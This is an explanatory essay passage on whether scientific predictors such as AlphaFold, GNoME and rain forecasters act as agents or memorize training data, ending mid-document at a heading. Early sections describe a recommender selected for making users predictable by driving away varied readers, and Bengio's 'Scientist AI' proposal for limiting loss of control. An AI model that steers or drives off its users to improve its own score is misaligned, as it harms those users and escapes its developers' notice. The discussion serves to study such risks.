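
A learner may have an incentive to change its own future data but never act on it. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist. Their main example is a service that recommends articles and predicts which ones its users will click. It can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict.

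Suppose version A of the service predicts 80 per cent of clicks correctly every month. Version B predicts 75 per cent in the first month, but it recommends such repetitive articles that people with varied tastes leave, and by the third month it predicts 90 per cent correctly. Ordinary supervised learning compares each prediction with the click that followed, so it does not reward recommending repetitive articles. But if the company tries both versions in different cities and keeps whichever is more accurate after three months, it will choose B and so reward driving users away, perhaps without anyone noticing.

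Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with small artificial tasks. In one, a learner repeatedly chose between an option with a larger immediate reward and an option with a smaller one that increased the next reward. Training credited each choice only with its immediate reward, so the learner should have chosen the first option every time. When they added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how learners learn based on their performance, some learners began to give up immediate reward to increase the next one. In a simulated recommendation service, strong meta-learners improved their scores partly by changing the users. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they seldom encountered the results of their own choices, largely removed the problem.

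These experiments show that we can't tell from the loss function alone whether training rewards a predictor for its long-term effects. Two developers could train with the same loss, and one could still reward those effects through the way they choose between models. So we also need to know how the developers compared models. GNoME's final networks were trained on calculated energies. Jumper and colleagues trained five AlphaFold networks and, for each protein, used the prediction with the highest confidence. Neither procedure compares models by what happened after people used them.

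If a company chose models this way for years, its predictor might start to look more like an agent, because its outputs would follow a pattern best explained by their later effects. But even version B doesn't have to represent its users leaving. It may just favor repetitive articles, and the company may have kept it because of the consequences.

### Designing proteins by searching through AlphaFold

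Biologists can also run AlphaFold in reverse, to look for a protein with a shape they want. In this method, called "hallucination", a program starts with a random amino-acid sequence, uses AlphaFold to predict its structure, and keeps changing the sequence until the predicted structure matches the shape they want. BindCraft, a widely used program of this kind, designs "binders", proteins that attach to a chosen target.

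BindCraft uses the same mathematics as training but changes something else. As *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains, it calculates the slope of a design loss with respect to the input sequence, whereas training calculates the slope with respect to the network's weights. The rule is

new input = old input − step size × slope of the design loss

We can do this with the rain forecaster by keeping its weight fixed at 5, so that the forecaster doesn't change, and searching for the humidity at which it forecasts 2 mm. At a starting humidity of 0.8, the forecast is 4 mm and the squared difference from 2 is 4. The slope with respect to humidity is 2 × (4 − 2) × 5 = 20. With a step size of 0.01, the humidity falls to 0.6 and the forecast to 3 mm. The next step gives 0.5 and 2.5 mm, and the search continues towards 0.4, where the forecast is exactly 2 mm.

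The 2 mm target came from the search, and the same forecaster would work equally well in a search for 1 mm or 4 mm. Similarly, people choose what goes into BindCraft's design loss, which includes AlphaFold's confidence and the number of contacts between the two proteins. In a 2026 breast cancer project, *Targeting the ERO1A–PDIA1 redox axis in triple-negative breast cancer with AI-designed minibinders*, the researchers chose the target protein, restricted the search to one region of it, picked four amino acids there for the binder to attach to, and set the binder's length at 55 to 65 amino acids. AlphaFold's role was to predict each candidate's structure.

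A search like this can also find inputs for which the predictor is wrong. If we searched for an input that made the rain forecaster predict 20 mm, we would get a humidity of 4, or 400 per cent, which is impossible. The forecaster is a straight line, so it gives a prediction even for that input. Similarly, a search that tries enough sequences may find one for which AlphaFold confidently predicts a bond that wouldn't form in a test tube. The search would keep that sequence because the design loss measures only the prediction.

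BindCraft includes some protection against this. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes how BindCraft first searches for a binder with a version of AlphaFold trained on complexes of several proteins. Another program then redesigns the parts of the binder that don't touch the target. Finally, BindCraft checks the result with a version of AlphaFold not trained on complexes. The two versions have much in common, though, so they may share some errors.

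*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* mentions a related doubt about how researchers compare design methods. Hallucination has tended to beat methods that generate binders directly, and one proposed reason is that it searches for high AlphaFold scores and researchers then judge the results by the same scores. In BindCraft's laboratory tests, however, between 10 and 100 per cent of the designed proteins did attach to their targets.

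If a search did exploit AlphaFold's errors, it would be odd to say that AlphaFold was deceiving anyone. It would make the same wrong prediction if a biologist entered that sequence by chance. The error would matter because the search selects sequences with high scores.

### When an agent calls a predictor

A language model that works as an agent can take over the researchers' part of this process. It could choose a target, run BindCraft, read the scores, and try another region of the target if the scores were poor. AlphaFold's outputs would then help determine which protein AlphaFold received next, and the loop would affect the outside world once the agent ordered the best designs from a laboratory.

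AlphaFold itself would have changed very little. It keeps no memory from one call to the next, and would return the same structure whether the request came from an agent, a student or a test program. Explaining why the agent tried a second region requires mentioning what the agent was trying to achieve, but the sequence and the weights are enough to explain why AlphaFold predicted a particular structure for that region. The situation would be different if developers then tuned AlphaFold on the agent's success, for example by rewarding predictions that led to more orders.

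A good predictor and a short program can together form an agent. Suppose a predictor estimates that the chance of a good harvest is 30 per cent if a valve opens in June and 80 per cent if it stays shut. A short program can compare the two estimates, pick the larger, and set the valve to match. The combined system saves water in June for the sake of the harvest, much as the trained irrigation controller does. As in the chess transformer's program, the predictor only supplies the numbers, and a separate line of code makes the choice.

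In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. They hope it would give people many of the benefits of advanced AI with less risk of losing control. One use they propose is research into how to build even more capable systems safely, because they consider it particularly dangerous to rely on agents for that work.

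They suggest several ways to keep such a system from becoming an agent. One is to give it a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. This would rule out the kind of selection that favoured the repetitive recommendation service. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions, which are about what would happen in a situation that may not be real. The town could ask its forecaster how much rain would fall if the cloud-seeding company never saw the forecast. The best answer is then 3 mm, and the forecaster can't improve its score by causing a flight. The town could check such answers by keeping the forecast secret on some evenings.

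One objection is that people will build agents out of a predictor anyway, as the watering example shows. A company that owned an excellent predictor would have strong commercial reasons to add the few lines of code that turn predictions into actions. A predictor without goals is therefore safe only if somebody controls what people connect it to, though this doesn't show that the predictor itself has a goal.

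Asking only about worlds in which nobody reads the answer has a deeper problem. Suppose 90 per cent of a bank's customers will withdraw their money if a trusted forecast says that more than half of them will, and 10 per cent will otherwise. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both come true, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even though the bank would survive the first and be destroyed by the second. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect the data, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

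Asking the counterfactual question of what would happen without a forecast avoids the choice. The system should answer 10 per cent, and here that answer would remain true after publication. At the bridge, the counterfactual answer is a delay of 30 minutes, but if the traffic service published it, drivers would find a delay of only 15. To be accurate, the service has to publish a forecast of 20 minutes, and to find that number in advance it needs a model of how drivers react to its forecasts. A system would also need such a model to steer drivers.

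## Has AlphaFold learned how proteins fold, or remembered structures?

AlphaFold approximates a function from protein sequences to recorded structures, which a network could do by learning how structure depends on sequence or by memorizing examples. Similarly, a rain forecaster could fit ten years of past evenings by learning how rain depends on humidity, or by storing every evening and looking up the most similar one. Both methods would do well on the stored evenings, so we could distinguish them only by testing on evenings unlike any of those. Researchers have therefore tested AlphaFold on proteins outside its training data and on altered versions of proteins inside it.

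### Where a correct structure can come from

When AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure correctly, the information could have come from:

- a template (the known structure of a related protein);
- the aligned sequences of related proteins, which contain clues about which parts of the chain touch;
- a structure that the network met in training and stored in its weights, often called a memorized template; or
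- general rules about which shapes a sequence can take, such as that two atoms can't occupy the same space.

The clues in related sequences come from mutations that occur in pairs. Suppose the tenth amino acid in a protein has a positive charge and touches the fiftieth, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes the tenth negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may work again only if the fiftieth becomes positive. Across thousands of related proteins, these two positions tend to change together, a pattern biologists call coevolution. A network can learn that positions which change together are usually close in the structure, even if it has learned nothing about electric charge.

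Templates usually matter least. *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information* states that AlphaFold 2 makes little use of them when it has a large alignment of related sequences. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 from scratch and found that templates added little on average to its accuracy early in training. The dispute is therefore mainly about the other three sources.

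### Proteins with two structures

A fold is the overall three-dimensional arrangement of a protein chain. Most proteins have one, but a fold-switching protein can take two distinct stable structures with the same sequence, for example at different temperatures or with different partners. Proteins tend to settle into low-energy structures. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues reasoned in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) that if AlphaFold had learned which structures have low energy, it should predict both of a fold-switching protein's structures.

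They tested 92 fold switchers. AlphaFold 2's exact training set isn't public, but OpenFold's included both structures of each protein, so AlphaFold 2's probably did too. About 85 per cent of the pairs were probably also in AlphaFold 3's training set. Besides standard runs, they tried two methods for getting more varied predictions from AlphaFold 2. SPEACH_AF hides some of the information in the alignment, and AF-cluster splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes a prediction from each group.

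| Method | Proteins with both structures predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, with and without templates | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 with SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 with AF-cluster | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Even with more than 280,000 predictions, the combined success rate was only 35 per cent. A lack of evidence in the alignments doesn't fully explain the failures, because a separate program found evidence of both structures in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, and AlphaFold 2 still missed the switch in 35 of those.

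AlphaFold's confidence estimates were also misleading. About 30 per cent of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither experimental structure, but among the most confident predictions the share was nearly 70 per cent. A biologist who kept only the most confident predictions would therefore have discarded many correct ones.

Chakravarty and colleagues then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins whose second structure AlphaFold could not have seen in training. Five are distant relatives of RfaH, a bacterial protein that switches folds. AlphaFold 2 and 3 predicted the switch in only one of them, the one most similar to RfaH. AF-cluster produced the second structure for four of the five, but with low confidence. It also produced that structure for two other relatives that experiments suggest don't switch.

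The sixth protein, Sa1, switches from a bundle of three helices to a different fold as the temperature changes, and AlphaFold never predicted the bundle. The last, BCCIPα, isn't known to switch folds, but its structure is very different from that of a human protein whose sequence is 80 per cent identical. More than half of the predictions gave BCCIPα the other protein's structure, and none gave the one that experimenters found.

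One success in seven is by itself weak evidence of memorization, because the sample is so small. If AlphaFold's true success rate on such proteins were still 35 per cent, it would get at most one of seven right about 23 per cent of the time. More sampling can also help find the right structure. A newer method has produced Sa1's bundle, although a related protein with that structure was probably in the training data.

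### Signs of a stored structure

RfaH provides stronger evidence. One end of this protein forms a bundle of helices when the protein is inactive and rearranges into a sheet of side-by-side strands when it becomes active. Chakravarty and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on RfaH with its alignment and looked at the prediction after each pass through the network. This end of the protein was a sheet after the first pass and turned increasingly into helices with further passes (recycling).

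AlphaFold draws a new sample of the alignment for each pass, so the later samples might have contained clues to the helices. To check, the team ran the network for a single pass on each of those samples, and it predicted a sheet every time. The related sequences were therefore evidence for the sheet, and the helices came from something else.

They next gave AlphaFold only the sequence of this end of the protein, with no related sequences and no recycling. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, but in experiments this piece folds into a sheet when it is made by itself. The helices are the shape the piece takes inside the complete, inactive protein, and that structure was probably in AlphaFold's training data.

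AlphaFold 2 predicted the paired form of XCL1, a human immune protein, from its sequence alone, after every method using related sequences had failed. Memory is the more likely explanation, since AlphaFold 2 usually does badly without related sequences, but a network that had learned how proteins fold could also make this correct prediction. The RfaH result is stronger evidence of memory because the prediction is wrong in the way a remembered structure would be. Even there, a crude rule about which amino acids favour helices might cause the same mistake.

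A more direct test is to retrain the network without the structure it has to predict. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a 2026 review, describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé trained without templates or alternative structures. CFold correctly predicted 57 per cent of the missing structures, mostly where a protein's two structures differed slightly or moderately. Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold on eight fold switchers from six families in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*. According to the review, CFold systematically failed on fold switchers whose second structure was missing from its training data.

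AlphaFold 2 probably predicted some fold switchers correctly because their structures were in its training data. The 57 per cent still matters, because CFold was not trained on those structures. CFold could predict an unseen structure when part of the protein shifted or turned, but not when the chain folded in a completely different way.

### Mutations that change nothing, and mutations that change a lot

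Another way to detect memorization is to alter a protein until its structure ought to change. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) reports testing AlphaFold 3 this way on 200 proteins. The predicted structures stayed the same when up to 40 per cent of the amino acids were mutated, including with mutations chosen to destabilise the protein, and when 10 per cent were deleted. This was true even of fold switchers known to change structure under such alterations.

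Some of this stability is correct, because natural proteins with half their amino acids in common usually have nearly the same structure. But natural selection has removed most of the mutations that would have ruined these proteins. The researchers deliberately introduced harmful mutations, and a prediction that stays the same after those is much harder to justify.

In the same study, AlphaFold 3's confidence scores identified the most accurate structure at most 35 per cent of the time. The scores correlated more closely with the quality of the templates in the training set than with the accuracy of the prediction. ESMFold, which works from a single sequence without an alignment, responded more to the mutations.

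Two studies from 2023 seem to show the opposite. In *AF2-Mutation*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023) looked for small changes to protein sequences that would mislead AlphaFold 2. They used proteins from the 2020 round of CASP, a regular contest to predict protein structures before they are published. Their program made three changes to a sequence, measured the effect on the prediction, and kept modifying the most damaging combinations. They scored each prediction from 0 to 100 by how well it reproduced the distances between nearby atoms.

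Replacing three amino acids lowered the score by 4.4 points on average. When the program could also insert and delete amino acids, the average loss was 10.8 points, and the largest was 46.6. Nearly all the changes the program found did more damage than random changes.

Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, changed up to five amino acids in each of 111 proteins connected with Covid-19. For each protein, they tried 20 random sets of changes, using only replacements that are fairly common in nature, and reported the set that altered AlphaFold's prediction most. The predictions before and after these changes were on average only about 35 per cent similar, on a scale where 100 per cent means that two structures match closely.

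Memorisation could explain why AlphaFold's prediction hardly responds to changes in 40 per cent of a protein and yet responds strongly to three or five changes. Suppose the rain forecaster has stored what fell on each date in past years and relies mainly on the date. Lowering the humidity from 0.8 to 0.3 would hardly affect its forecast, but moving the date by one day might affect it a lot, even though humidity matters more for rain than a one-day difference in date. Most changes to the weather readings would have no effect, but a search for damaging changes would soon find the date.

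For AlphaFold, the alignment may play a similar role to the date. A mutated protein often has the same closest relatives as the original, so the network receives largely the same clues. Yuan and colleagues' results also depended on the alignment. To save time, their search adjusted the original alignment instead of building a new one for each mutated sequence. The average loss was 33.3 points with these adjusted alignments, but fell to 10.8 when they built proper alignments for the final sequences.

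The studies also measured different things. The two 2023 studies tested attacks on AlphaFold 2 and reported the worst changes they found. Alkhouri and colleagues compared one prediction with another, and no experiment shows which was more accurate. Some of their original predictions also had low confidence. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a loose link, a small change may swing one part relative to the other and produce a very low similarity score, even though both parts keep their shapes.

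Yuan and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions for the mutated proteins with the experimental structure of the original protein, because nobody had measured the mutated proteins' structures. Inserting or deleting three amino acids can change a protein's actual structure, so some of the drop in score may come from correct predictions. The attacks show that AlphaFold 2 can be unstable, but they only roughly measure how often it was wrong.

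### Removing a binding site

Co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. They make it easier to test how well a network has learned physics, because the network should stop placing a molecule in a binding site that can no longer hold it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 this way in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*.

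One of their examples was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the binding site help to hold it. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP, in three different ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held the ATP;
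- with phenylalanine, a bulky one, which fills the site; or
- with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity.

All four models still put ATP in the site after the change to glycine. When phenylalanine filled the site, some models moved the ATP a little, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside. Several predictions had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues also simulated the physical forces on the altered proteins to estimate how often ATP would stay bound. It was bound 61 per cent of the time in the original protein, 42 per cent after the change to glycine, and never after either of the other changes. Predicting that ATP would stay bound was therefore defensible for the glycine version, but not for the version with a site full of phenylalanine.

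CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on a protein and drug that were not. Three of the four models again kept the drug in almost the same place after every change. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Among the predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed the molecule correctly in 78 per cent of the intact proteins, and still put it in the original position in 42 to 52 per cent of the changed proteins.

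The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which weakens its hold on the protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the binding site. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, although in the simulation it was still bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ATP away, but only after the last replacement.

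These failures don't have to come from structures stored in the weights. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for relatives of the mutated protein would very probably return the same sequences and templates as before. Much of the network's input would still describe a protein with an intact binding site. This helps explain the mistake, but a model that gave enough weight to physical forces would still have predicted that ATP no longer fitted.

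If the models rely on remembered training examples, they should be less accurate on unfamiliar cases. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) reports that four co-folding methods, tested on 2,600 complexes, predicted a complex correctly more often when it was more similar to their training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* (2026) also reports that co-folding methods did much worse on complexes that didn't overlap with their training data. Unfamiliar complexes may also be harder for other reasons, so these comparisons don't measure exactly how much the methods rely on memory.

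Novelty matters less when only the small molecule is new. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes a test on hundreds of molecules that bind to one enzyme, including many unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 90 to 92 per cent of the molecules in the right part of the enzyme, compared with 80 per cent for a conventional docking program, which fits molecules into a known protein structure. Finding the right area is easier than predicting the exact position, and the enzyme's binding site was already well known. Still, a model could not have done this by recalling each molecule's position.

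### Leaving out whole kinds of protein

A network can't have memorized a fold that its training data didn't contain. Ahdritz and colleagues used this fact to test how well OpenFold generalizes. They relied on a standard classification that sorts proteins into 4 broad classes, 42 architectures within those classes, and 1,385 more specific topologies.

The researchers removed 100 topologies from the training data, trained new networks on some or all of the rest, and tested them on proteins from the missing 100. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how well it reproduced distances within the protein. Even a network trained on only 5 per cent of the topologies, about 2,000 protein chains, reached nearly 0.6. A network trained on one of the 42 architectures did about as well on architectures absent from its training data. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median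 score of 0.62 when it won CASP in 2018.

Proteins contain helices and sheets in various proportions. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one network almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Surprisingly, each scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain helices and sheets. The first network's training data included a few sheets and the second's included a few helices, but neither network could have retrieved complete structures of the kind it had to predict.

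These networks used no templates, so their success had to come from rules or from clues in related sequences, probably mainly the clues. Ahdritz and colleagues trained these networks only briefly, and report that networks at this stage haven't yet learned to approximate energy as the finished model does. A network that had learned only how to turn coevolution into distances might do well here, because that skill applies to any fold. Its success would be real generalisation, but wouldn't show that it had learned why proteins fold.

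### Judging structures without any relatives

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that the finished AlphaFold 2 has also learned something about energy. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near a protein's true structure and generally worse for shapes the protein is less likely to take, not the physical quantity.

One can picture this score as the height of a landscape with many valleys, where the true structure lies at the bottom of the deepest. Checking the height at one spot is easy, but finding the deepest valley among an astronomical number of possible shapes is hard. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that the related sequences lead AlphaFold to the right valley, and that its later layers then move downhill. (Whether moving downhill would amount to having a goal is a separate question.)

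They tested this by taking away the related sequences and giving AlphaFold a candidate structure to judge. For each protein, they did the following:

1. They supplied the protein's sequence and, in the slot for templates, one candidate structure, which might be nearly right or badly wrong.
2. They removed the candidate's own sequence and most of its side chains, so that AlphaFold couldn't recognise a good candidate by its matching sequence.
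3. They multiplied AlphaFold's two confidence scores by the similarity between the candidate and the structure that AlphaFold produced.

For example, a candidate with confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95 to AlphaFold's output scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. Another candidate, with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, scores 0.24. If AlphaFold can rank structures by accuracy, the first candidate should be closer to the true structure.

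The team applied this to 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. They measured how well the scores ranked the candidates, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. AlphaFold averaged 0.925. DeepAccNet, a neural network built for this task, averaged 0.831, and the energy formula in Rosetta, a widely used physics-based program, averaged 0.760.

AlphaFold might have been recognising these proteins from its training. When Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it only the sequences, its predictions were poor, averaging 0.408 for similarity to the true structures on a scale from 0 to 1. So it couldn't recall most of the structures from the sequence, although recognising a structure may be easier than recalling it. They also tested candidate structures from the 2020 round of CASP, whose proteins are newer than AlphaFold 2's training data, and AlphaFold again beat every method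 that had entered that part of the contest.

The score also depends on whether the structure suits the particular sequence. Roney and Ovchinnikov ran the procedure in reverse, fixing a backbone and searching for sequences that scored well with it. On average, 29.1 per cent of the amino acids in the resulting sequences matched those of the natural protein, about the same as with Rosetta and similar programs. If the score had depended only on whether the backbone looked like a normal protein, it could not have guided the search towards the natural sequence.

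But the same method failed on fold switchers. Chakravarty and colleagues used it to decide which of a protein's two structures has the lower energy, and it was right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. The tasks are quite different, because most of Roney and Ovchinnikov's candidates were flawed in some way, while both structures of a fold switcher are real and well formed, and their energies may differ only slightly. AlphaFold's score seems to be good at rejecting implausible structures but too coarse to choose between plausible ones.

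### Rare structures in Boltz-2

A protein in a cell moves between structures and spends more time in those with lower energy. Diffusion models such as Boltz-2 also produce a range of structures. If such a model had fully learned the physics, it would produce each structure about as often as the real protein adopts it.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, measured these frequencies in Boltz-2. Some structures are so rare that seeing one would take millions of predictions. The method takes a completed run, slightly changes the noise from some step onwards, and regenerates the run from there. It steers the search towards rare structures, then corrects for the steering to estimate how often the unmodified model would produce each one.

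The clearest sign of learned physics came from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps to build other proteins. Boltz-2's training data includes a compact form and an open form of EF-Tu. Boltz-2 also produced, with a probability of 0.018 per cent, a half-open form unlike anything in that data. Hasyim checked the path between the compact and open forms with two standard approximations of the physical forces. One showed an energy minimum exactly at the half-open form, which suggests that the protein could pause there. The other showed the energy still rising at that point, so the half-open form is plausible but not confirmed.

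Other results look like memorisation. In one complex of a protein and a small molecule, every position Boltz-2 predicted for the small molecule was at least 20 ångströms from the correct one (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom). The predicted positions also resembled examples in the training data far more than the correct position did. Yet the same model generalised in another complex, where it found the correct position 74 per cent of the time even though that position was unlike anything in the training data.

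The predicted frequencies were wrong in nearly every case. Experiments show that chignolin, a tiny designed protein, is unfolded about 45 per cent of the time, but Boltz-2 predicted a 0.0025 per cent chance of it leaving its folded state. Experiments also show that EF-Tu is open when it binds a molecule called GDP, but Boltz-2 almost always predicts the compact form. One explanation is that most of the training data consists of single experimental structures, which show one arrangement of a protein and give little information about how often the protein leaves it.

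### How weak is AlphaFold on new folds?

People sometimes say that AlphaFold is weak on novel folds, but overall contest results don't show whether this is true. *OpenProteinSet* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6 out of 100 on 90 protein domains from the 2022 round of CASP, an average that combines new folds with familiar ones.

*AlphaFold2 reveals commonalities and novelties in protein structure space* (2023) covers about 370,000 of AlphaFold's confident predictions for 21 species, and 92 per cent of them belong to known families of structures. Researchers examined 618 of the possible new families by hand and confirmed only 25. Evolution may reuse the same folds, or AlphaFold may be confident mainly about folds like those it was trained on. The survey left out predictions with low confidence, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

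Ahdritz and colleagues provide better evidence from networks trained without whole groups of folds, and their results suggest that the common description is too broad. A network can predict a fold it has never seen if the protein has many relatives whose sequences show which parts touch. Roney and Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold 2 generally failed on proteins from the 2020 contest without those relatives, although it could still recognise a good structure when they supplied one.

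A protein with a familiar fold can also be difficult for AlphaFold to predict. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* describes designed proteins with a common fold but unusual geometry. AlphaFold 2 predicted only 56.6 per cent of them to within 1.5 ångströms of the intended design. Further training on similar designs raised this to 97 per cent. The network could represent these shapes, but its original training had not led it to predict them reliably.

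AlphaFold is therefore least reliable when the right answer differs from what the related sequences and the training data suggest. Examples include the second structures of fold switchers, the binding sites that Masters and colleagues destroyed, and BCCIPα, which has a close relative with a different structure. AlphaFold has learned much more than a list of structures, since it can assemble folds it has never seen and reject bad candidates without using related sequences. But its knowledge of energy is too rough to correct for strong, misleading clues. This is a serious limitation for a biologist who wants to know how a mutation damages a protein, because AlphaFold may confidently return the structure of the healthy version.

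## Where do materials and weather predictors fail?

Biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with many thousands of measured structures. Chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the crystals on GNoME's list, so most of the argument about GNoME is over what the list contains and whether anyone could make those crystals. Weather forecasters can check each forecast against the actual weather within days.

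### What chemists found on GNoME's list

Merchant and colleagues called their roughly 380,000 new stable crystals "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". They counted more than 45,500 new structure types, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. When they recalculated the energies with a more accurate approximation, 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable. They also checked GNoME's results against 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since they took their starting data from it. GNoME had found 2,202 of these, and the structures matched in 91 per cent of those cases.

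Cheetham and Seshadri, who have spent decades making new compounds, drew ten crystals at random from the list. They searched for each one in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of structures found by experiment, and found a known counterpart for all ten.

One of the ten, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, has the same structure as the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N, and the same ratio of elements if hafnium (Hf), zirconium (Zr) and niobium (Nb) are counted as one metal. Together they make up 4 + 11 + 1 = 16 atoms, alongside 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, a ratio of 4 : 2 : 1. Hafnium and zirconium are one of the most similar pairs of elements in the periodic table, and niobium would probably mix with them too. The predicted crystal would be new only if each of the three metals occupied its own positions.

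A simpler entry, TbSmSeO₂, shows why that is unlikely. GNoME's version puts terbium (Tb) and samarium (Sm) in separate positions. If the two metals shared those positions at random, the crystal would be a variant of the known compound La₂SeO₂. Heat favours random mixing, because atoms can be mixed in far more ways than they can be neatly ordered. For two metals in equal amounts, mixing lowers the free energy, which decides what is stable at a given temperature, by

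*kT* ln 2 per metal atom

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt. Two of the five atoms in the formula are metals, so the advantage averages about 30 thousandths per atom. Keeping terbium and samarium apart would have to save more energy than that. The two ions have the same charge and almost the same radius, 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms, so the saving is probably tiny.

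At absolute zero, *T* is 0, so mixing has no such advantage. GNoME was trained on the energies of crystals at that temperature, with one element in each position, so an ordered arrangement can make the list even if its energy is only slightly lower.

The same problem shows up in the list as a whole. Separating similar atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. Cheetham and Seshadri found that the four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and together cover about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it covers about 1 per cent of structures.

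Artificial ordering may also explain part of the disagreement about new structure types, since a program that compares ordered structures can count a new ordering of a known crystal as a new type. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures and found that they combine elements in new ways but within ordinary types of structure. The sample was curated, so it may not represent the full list.

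### The network, its training data and the word "material"

GNoME's average error of 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom measures how closely it reproduces the calculated energies. A network with no error would still have put TbSmSeO₂ on the list, because the calculation itself favours the ordered crystal.

The energy calculations removed the unstable crystals that the network had accepted, so its remaining errors are mostly stable crystals that it wrongly rejected.

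Choosing crystals for their low calculated energy also favours those whose energy the calculation underestimates, and no later step removed these errors. Cheetham and Seshadri cite TbSmF₃₀, which contains molecules of fluorine gas, and consider this highly improbable at ordinary pressure. They suggest that such entries may come from a known difficulty in calculating energies for compounds that involve a gas. The chemist Robert Palgrave said in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* that most high-school students could see something wrong with another prediction, H₂O₁₁.

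Other criticisms of GNoME don't concern its predicted energies. More than 41,000 entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes them impractical even if the calculations are right. Cheetham and Seshadri also reserve the word "material" for a compound with some demonstrated use, so by their definition GNoME has proposed compounds but found no materials. This is a reasonable complaint about GNoME's publicity.

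Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all claims in the paper. It said scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals, and that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. Cheetham and Seshadri partly agree, since they find many of the compositions credible and expect some strikingly new compounds among them. But DeepMind's points don't answer the objection that similar metals would mix.

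Nobody knows how much of the list this objection affects. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on the ICSD to predict from a compound's formula whether different elements share positions in the crystal. It was right for 90 per cent of held-out compounds. It predicts mixing in 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's crystals and 39 to 47 per cent of those in the Materials Project, depending on the confidence threshold. Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's compositions are very different from the network's training data, so the estimate for GNoME is uncertain.

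*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a far lower figure. Its program linked 0.73 per cent of the GNoME structures it covered to a mixed crystal already known from experiments. The paper treats this as a lower limit, because the program can find only mixed crystals in the database, and manual inspection found many more plausible links.

The make-up of the list suggests the true share is much closer to the higher estimate. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a model to pick out the GNoME crystals that chemists could probably make. Of the selected crystals with four elements, 81 per cent contain at least three metals, compared with 23 per cent of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. Most of these metal-rich crystals include two metals of similar size, which makes the metals more likely to mix.

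### Trying to make the crystals

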